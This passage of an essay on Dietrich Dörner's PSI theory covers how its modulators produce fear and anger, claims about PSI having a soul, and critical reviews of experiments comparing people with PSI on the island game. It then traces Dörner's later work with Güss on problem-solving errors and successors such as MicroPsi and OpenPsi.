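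### How settings amount to fear or anger

Emotion comes from the modulators, general settings that change how all the program's thinking runs. The parts described so far could run without anything one would call emotion. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), which adapts PSI to conversational programs, describes needs as determining what an agent pursues and modulators as determining how it does so.

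The most general modulator is activation, which rises with the number and strength of unmet needs. High activation raises the selection threshold, the lead that a rival need must have before it can take over. When the thirsty creature was on its way to the sunflowers, thirst led by 0.37, so it would stop to drink with a threshold of 0.1 but roll past the puddle with one of 0.5. High activation also makes the program compare things in less detail. This is faster, but the creature may mistake a place that resembles its goal for the goal. Its plans become short, rough and too optimistic. Low certainty makes it break off more often to check its surroundings.

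Dörner and colleagues illustrate this with a creature that meets an unexpected obstacle on its way to water. Its certainty at first falls by more than the event warrants. If certainty stands at 0.9 and the surprise warrants a drop of 0.1, it may fall to 0.7 before recovering to 0.8. During this dip, activation rises sharply, and the creature stops what it is doing and looks around. An observer would say it had had a fright. If the obstacle is also hard to move, competence falls and activation rises further.

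The creature's reaction then depends on how much competence it has left. With a lot, activation stays moderate and the creature examines the obstacle calmly. With a moderate amount, it attacks, rather blindly because the level of detail is low, and this pattern is anger. With little competence, it flees, or watches from a distance and approaches hesitantly, which is fear. In 1983 Dörner had used a separate rule for the emergency reaction, with aggression at first and flight as competence fell. Here the same order results from settings that operate all the time.

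The authors conclude, "One can replace emotions by these concepts!" They say the same of curiosity, surprise, resignation and arrogance. Temperament can also come from fixed settings. A creature whose competence drops sharply after each failure is quickly discouraged, while one whose competence drops little and recovers strongly keeps trying. They also gave PSI a face, with muscles tied to these quantities, so that a sudden loss of certainty at low competence opens the eyes and mouth wide. The face made it easier to see when the behaviour was not human at all, and by their own account the early versions were pitiful in this respect.

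### Whether the steam engine has a soul

Dörner and colleagues call PSI "without doubt" an autonomous being, since it finds its own water and fuel and nobody looks after it. They also argue that it has a soul in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle saw the soul as the principle of living things, which they take to mean whatever gives behaviour its direction, and PSI is directed by a principle of striving.

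A refrigerator also works towards a particular state. The authors raise this example but decline to discuss whether a refrigerator would then be alive and have a soul. They add only that anyone who keeps developing a simple control loop will arrive at systems that are hard not to call "living". PSI differs a good deal from a refrigerator because it has competing needs and learns where to satisfy them. But the definition they borrow requires neither, so having a soul in this sense means less than the phrase suggests.

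Dörner took the idea to general readers in *Bauplan für eine Seele* (1999) ("Blueprint for a soul"), an 832-page book. The publisher calls computers stupid, says there is no intelligence without feelings, and credits Dörner with the view that people can give a machine a soul once they know what a soul is. In a passage quoted for the 2001 paperback, Dörner says that to explain the soul he must understand it as an information-processing system. He adds that it is of course not a machine in the sense that a vacuum cleaner is.

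Dörner starts from the premise that the soul is a system that processes information. On this view, helplessness is a state of that system, and any system in that state is helpless. The obvious objection is that a system can regulate something without feeling anything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without feeling cold, and a program can lower a number labelled "competence" without feeling helpless. Dörner's premise leaves no room for this distinction between regulation and feeling.

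*Das Leben von Ψ* applies this to PSI's speech. In the simulation runs, the creature comments on what it is doing, and at one point it says that everything is too hard and that it cannot manage. The programmers wrote the sentences, but the creature's inner state determines when each one appears. Dörner and colleagues insist that they did not add expressions of helplessness to make PSI seem human. "Ψ feels helpless in this situation!" they write, because its competence level really has fallen, which changes what it does next.

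This is a good answer to the charge of play-acting. A doll that cries when someone presses a button has nothing inside that corresponds to distress, whereas PSI's complaint reflects a quantity that also makes it more hesitant and more likely to flee. The answer is weaker against someone who thinks that feeling helpless is also an experience, because that person can accept everything the authors say about the competence level and still doubt that PSI feels anything. The program's behaviour cannot settle the matter, since both sides expect it to be the same.

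The authors warned readers not to take the "I" in PSI's comments seriously, because the program could not make itself an object of its own thought. For the same reason, they said, it could not feel love, jealousy, pride or grief, though it could become depressed. To grieve, it would have to look back over its life, see how much some place or person had meant to it, and understand that this would never return. They believed they already knew how to add this ability, and referred to a 1998 book by Tisdale on self-reflection and consciousness.

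## Tests of PSI, students and successors, and the years after retirement (1998–2026)

Dörner's group tested PSI by having people and the program play the same games. Bartl and Dörner (1998) began with a simulation named BioLab. In *Comparing the behaviour of PSI with human behaviour in the BioLab game*, they compared how efficiently people and PSI satisfied their needs and how many of their actions had any effect. Later comparisons mostly used the island with 45 places.

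### People and program on the same island

In *Detje, in *„Insel“*, explains

 the story that players read before they began. They sat on an imaginary ship off a volcanic island in the South Seas and steered a robot, James, with mouse clicks. Their job was to collect nucleotides, an invented reactor fuel that leaves no radioactive waste. A player could find them by hammering rocks, sieving dunes or shaking trees. Each one earned 20 pfennigs, but a player who let James run dry or fall apart paid five nucleotides for a new robot. When PSI played, nobody sat at the controls. The program was James, and the robot's hunger, thirst and damage were its own needs.

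The rules were the same for people and PSI, but the conditions were not identical, although Detje describes them that way. People already knew what hammers and trees are, and they learned from the instructions that James could burn oily plants, which PSI had to find out for itself.

Detje (1999), in *PSI plays "island"*, compared 19 runs of the PSI program, each 300 cycles long, with 29 people who played for an hour. On average, the people visited 31 places and collected 39 of the 80 nucleotides, while PSI visited 29 places and collected 42. But PSI changed places much more often and handled objects much less. People preferred to examine what they could already see, perhaps because they had some idea of how objects might affect each other, such as a hammer and a rock.

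The similar totals are weaker evidence than they look, because a longer run gives the program more time to collect nucleotides and there is no obvious rule for how many cycles equal an hour of human play. The program's results also varied much more than the people's, with a standard deviation of 18 nucleotides against 10.

A slightly modified version did worse. In Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* ("Introducing a need for affiliation in PSI"), the program collected only about 26 nucleotides per run, fewer than people did, although it explored more places and broke down about as often. It also planned poorly. In an average run it tried to plan 67 times but carried out only four plans, and only one plan succeeded across all twenty runs. The program survived mainly by trial and error and by repeating actions that had worked before.

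Dörner and Starker reported a closer match in *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (2004). They compared 20 people with 20 PSIs over two hours of play or the equivalent, using eight measures that included successful moves, breakdowns and nucleotides found. The average profiles looked much alike, and the canonical correlation between the two groups was 0.88. This statistic weights each group's measures so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. With eight measures and only 20 players in each group, this weighting alone can produce a high figure.

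### Fitting a program to a person

The 20 PSIs had different settings, or "personalities". The main objection to the comparisons is that a program with enough adjustable settings can match a great deal of behaviour without working as people do.

Detje prints one of the program's personality files, which contains 26 numbers. Each of seven needs has three, which set its importance, how fast it grows and how far it falls when the creature satisfies it. Two more control memory and three control the modulators. A researcher who can adjust all 26 to match eight measures of behaviour has a lot of freedom in fitting the program to the data. The forgetting rate in this file is zero, so runs that used the file could not test Dörner's idea that forgetting helps the creature form abstract concepts.

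The Bamberg group regarded PSI's adjustability as a strength. Detje reports that systematic changes in the modulator settings produced systematic changes in behaviour, and that Dörner had reproduced very different players "exactly" on the main measures by changing these settings alone. The basic design stayed the same, so differences between people could be differences of degree within one kind of mind. Elkady's dissertation, *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities* (2006), which Dörner supervised, applied this idea to forty players. Some put nucleotides first, some put survival first, some balanced their needs and some kept to a stereotyped routine. Elkady simulated these strategies with different PSI settings.

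This shows that PSI can represent many kinds of player, as a theory of personality should, but not that a player's mind has those settings. A better test would fit the settings to a person's first session and then use them to predict the second. If the same settings also predicted how that person ran a chocolate factory, the case would be much stronger.

Comparing two versions of PSI that differ in only one part avoids some of this difficulty. Dörner and Starker ran their 20 PSIs again with arousal and level of detail fixed at medium values, and called these PSIs without emotions. The PSIs with emotions broke down less often and collected far more nucleotides, although they visited fewer different places. Hille, a doctoral student at Bamberg, had found a similar advantage in an earlier version of the program.

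Dörner and Starker concluded that emotions help a creature adjust its behaviour to its situation. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that variable settings worked better than settings fixed at a medium value. That value may have been a bad choice, and they would have had to try other fixed values to rule that out.

Detje's experiment with affiliation shows more clearly how one need affects the rest. PSI lived alone, so Detje put teddy bears on the island and gave it a new action, kissing, which satisfied its need for company. He ran each version twenty times. When PSI had the need but no teddy, it wandered more and approached fewer objects. It also switched between needs only about four times per run, compared with thirteen before, because a need it could never satisfy kept controlling its behaviour. With eight teddies, it was more active than the original PSI and broke down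 slightly less often, even though it had one more need to satisfy. Detje thought its successes with the teddies had given it something like self-confidence.

The teddies stood in for other PSIs. Dörner and Jürgen Gerdes later simulated populations of mice and followed their friendships and enmities in harsh and easy surroundings.

### Retirement and the work with Güss

In 2002 Dörner and five colleagues, including Detje, Gerdes and Schaub, published *Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens* ("The mechanics of the soul's carriage"), a formal account of the theory. He retired in 2005. Bamberg made him an "Emeritus of Excellence" in 2010, and he was still listed as an examiner in a university list of December 2025.

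His main co-author in these years was C. Dominik Güss, a psychologist at the University of North Florida who had studied complex problem solving in several countries. In 2011 they published an analysis of Hitler's decisions as commander-in-chief, with a Latin subtitle that means roughly "utmost confidence and excessive fear". According to their summary in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022), Hitler underestimated his opponents, overestimated his own abilities and blamed failures on scapegoats such as Jews or the general staff. He rarely examined his own thinking and stuck to methods that no longer suited the situation, as at Stalingrad.

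These habits resemble those of unsuccessful mayors in the Lohhausen simulation. But when a disaster is already known, it is easy to find errors that seem to lead to it, as Dörner and Güss themselves warn in their 2022 paper. The evidence about Hitler's advisers needs particular care, because surviving generals had good reason to blame him in their memoirs.

Dörner and Güss gave English readers an overview of the theory in *PSI* (2013), which covers needs, memory, planning and emotion, as well as possible links to particular brain areas. The list of human needs in their later work also includes sexuality, a need the steam engine did not have.

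In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) applied the theory to an American participant who thought aloud while playing Winfire, in which a commander sends trucks and helicopters to protect towns from forest fires. He could not work out how the helicopters picked up water. As the fires spread, he said, "water thing is making me mad", and soon afterwards he said he was in big trouble. Güss and colleagues infer that he needed certainty, because he did not understand the controls, and competence, because he could not stop the fires. Failure made him angry and aroused, and he stopped thinking through his options in detail. They predict that people in this state will give too little thought to side effects and long-term consequences.

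The transcript illustrates the theory but cannot show that it is better than its rivals. Güss and colleagues also compare PSI with David McClelland's theory of achievement motivation and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. When the player says he is not clear how to get trucks to the fire, they interpret the remark as showing achievement motivation under McClelland's theory, a need for esteem under Maslow's, and needs for certainty and competence under Dörner's. They rate PSI first or joint first on all five of their criteria, but the ratings are not very informative because Dörner was one of the raters. The paper's seven predictions are more useful because other researchers can test them.

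### Twenty-four ways to go wrong

For their 2022 paper, Dörner and Güss studied 724 participants, 75 of them German and Austrian managers and the rest students from five countries. In computer simulations, some participants fought fires (Winfire), some helped a people called the Moros in the Sahel, and others ran a chocolate company in Vienna. Dörner and Güss observed them much as an ethnographer would and described 24 errors, which they arranged by the steps of problem solving, from noticing a problem to checking the results.

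One error is to reuse a successful plan without checking that it still fits. A team running the chocolate company correctly saw that the company had too few orders and took steps that raised sales. When sales of one product later fell, the team took the same steps. This time the problem was too few sales representatives, but nobody checked because they thought they knew how sales worked.

Another error is to treat the present as if it would last. Some Winfire players saw no flames and decided they could wait. But fire engines are slow and fires spread fast, so a commander should use the quiet time to place the engines near the towns. A third error is to collect information for too long. Some groups had three hours to help the Moros and spent ninety minutes studying the situation before they made any decisions.

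Dörner and Güss explain such errors by the interaction of thinking, motivation and emotion. People protect their feeling of competence, sometimes in ways that harm their performance on the task. The chocolate team's early success made it confident that it knew what to do, and a player who ignores future fires doesn't have to think about whether he can cope with them. This develops Dörner's earlier explanation of why people avoid checking the results of their decisions, and it helps explain why intelligent people made errors even when they had the information they needed.

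But Dörner and Güss use the same need to explain opposite errors. They say that waiting protects the feeling of competence, but also that reacting too quickly strengthens it, as when a player sends a truck to ground that has already burned. Both may be true of different people. Predicting which error someone will make, however, would require measuring that person's sense of competence beforehand. Dörner and Güss did not do this or count how often each error occurred. Their list is a good guide to what can go wrong, and they present it as a starting point for experiments.

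They also return to Chernobyl and again call human error the principal cause, despite the safety advisers' revised report of 1992.

### PSI outside Bamberg

People outside Dörner's group did the most to bring PSI into artificial intelligence. Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist, developed MicroPsi from PSI. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (2016), Bach dates the first version to 2003–2007 and describes it as a framework for simulating agents that explore virtual worlds.

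Bach kept PSI's needs and modulators. He also kept Dörner's way of building memory from networks of simple units, but turned it into a general toolkit that programmers could use to build different agents for different worlds. The bigger change was in purpose. Dörner wanted to know whether PSI behaved like the people who played his games. Frank Ritter, who edited the series that included Bach's book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, says the book's models are explorations of how one might build a mind, not validated models of human cognition. A MicroPsi agent can therefore count as a success without making the human mistakes that had been the focus of Dörner's research since Tanaland.

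OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at general artificial intelligence, took a smaller part of the theory. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, worked with Zhenhua Cai and others on OpenPsi, a model of how emotions arise and what they do. *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013) formalized part of Dörner's theory, borrowed technical ideas from MicroPsi and applied the result to video games. In a related paper, *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, they wrote that PSI had had little influence on computer scientists who model emotion because it was written as psychology.

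*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) examined what happens when several PSIs need one another, which was also the question behind Detje's teddy bears. Its simulated agents had needs that included affiliation, certainty and competence. They helped members of their own group and were adversarial towards outsiders. When the researchers added a bias against the other group, the agents attacked its members and their own group became more cohesive.

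The increase in cohesion is the more interesting result, because the researchers had built in only hostility to outsiders. Helping one's own group is less surprising in agents designed to need its acceptance. The researchers also found that changing the settings could alter behaviour dramatically, so the simulation shows how such groups might form but is weak evidence that human groups form this way. A 2026 design for conversational programs used PSI's needs and modulators. Such programs don't need water, as PSI did, but they may still have to choose between competing goals.
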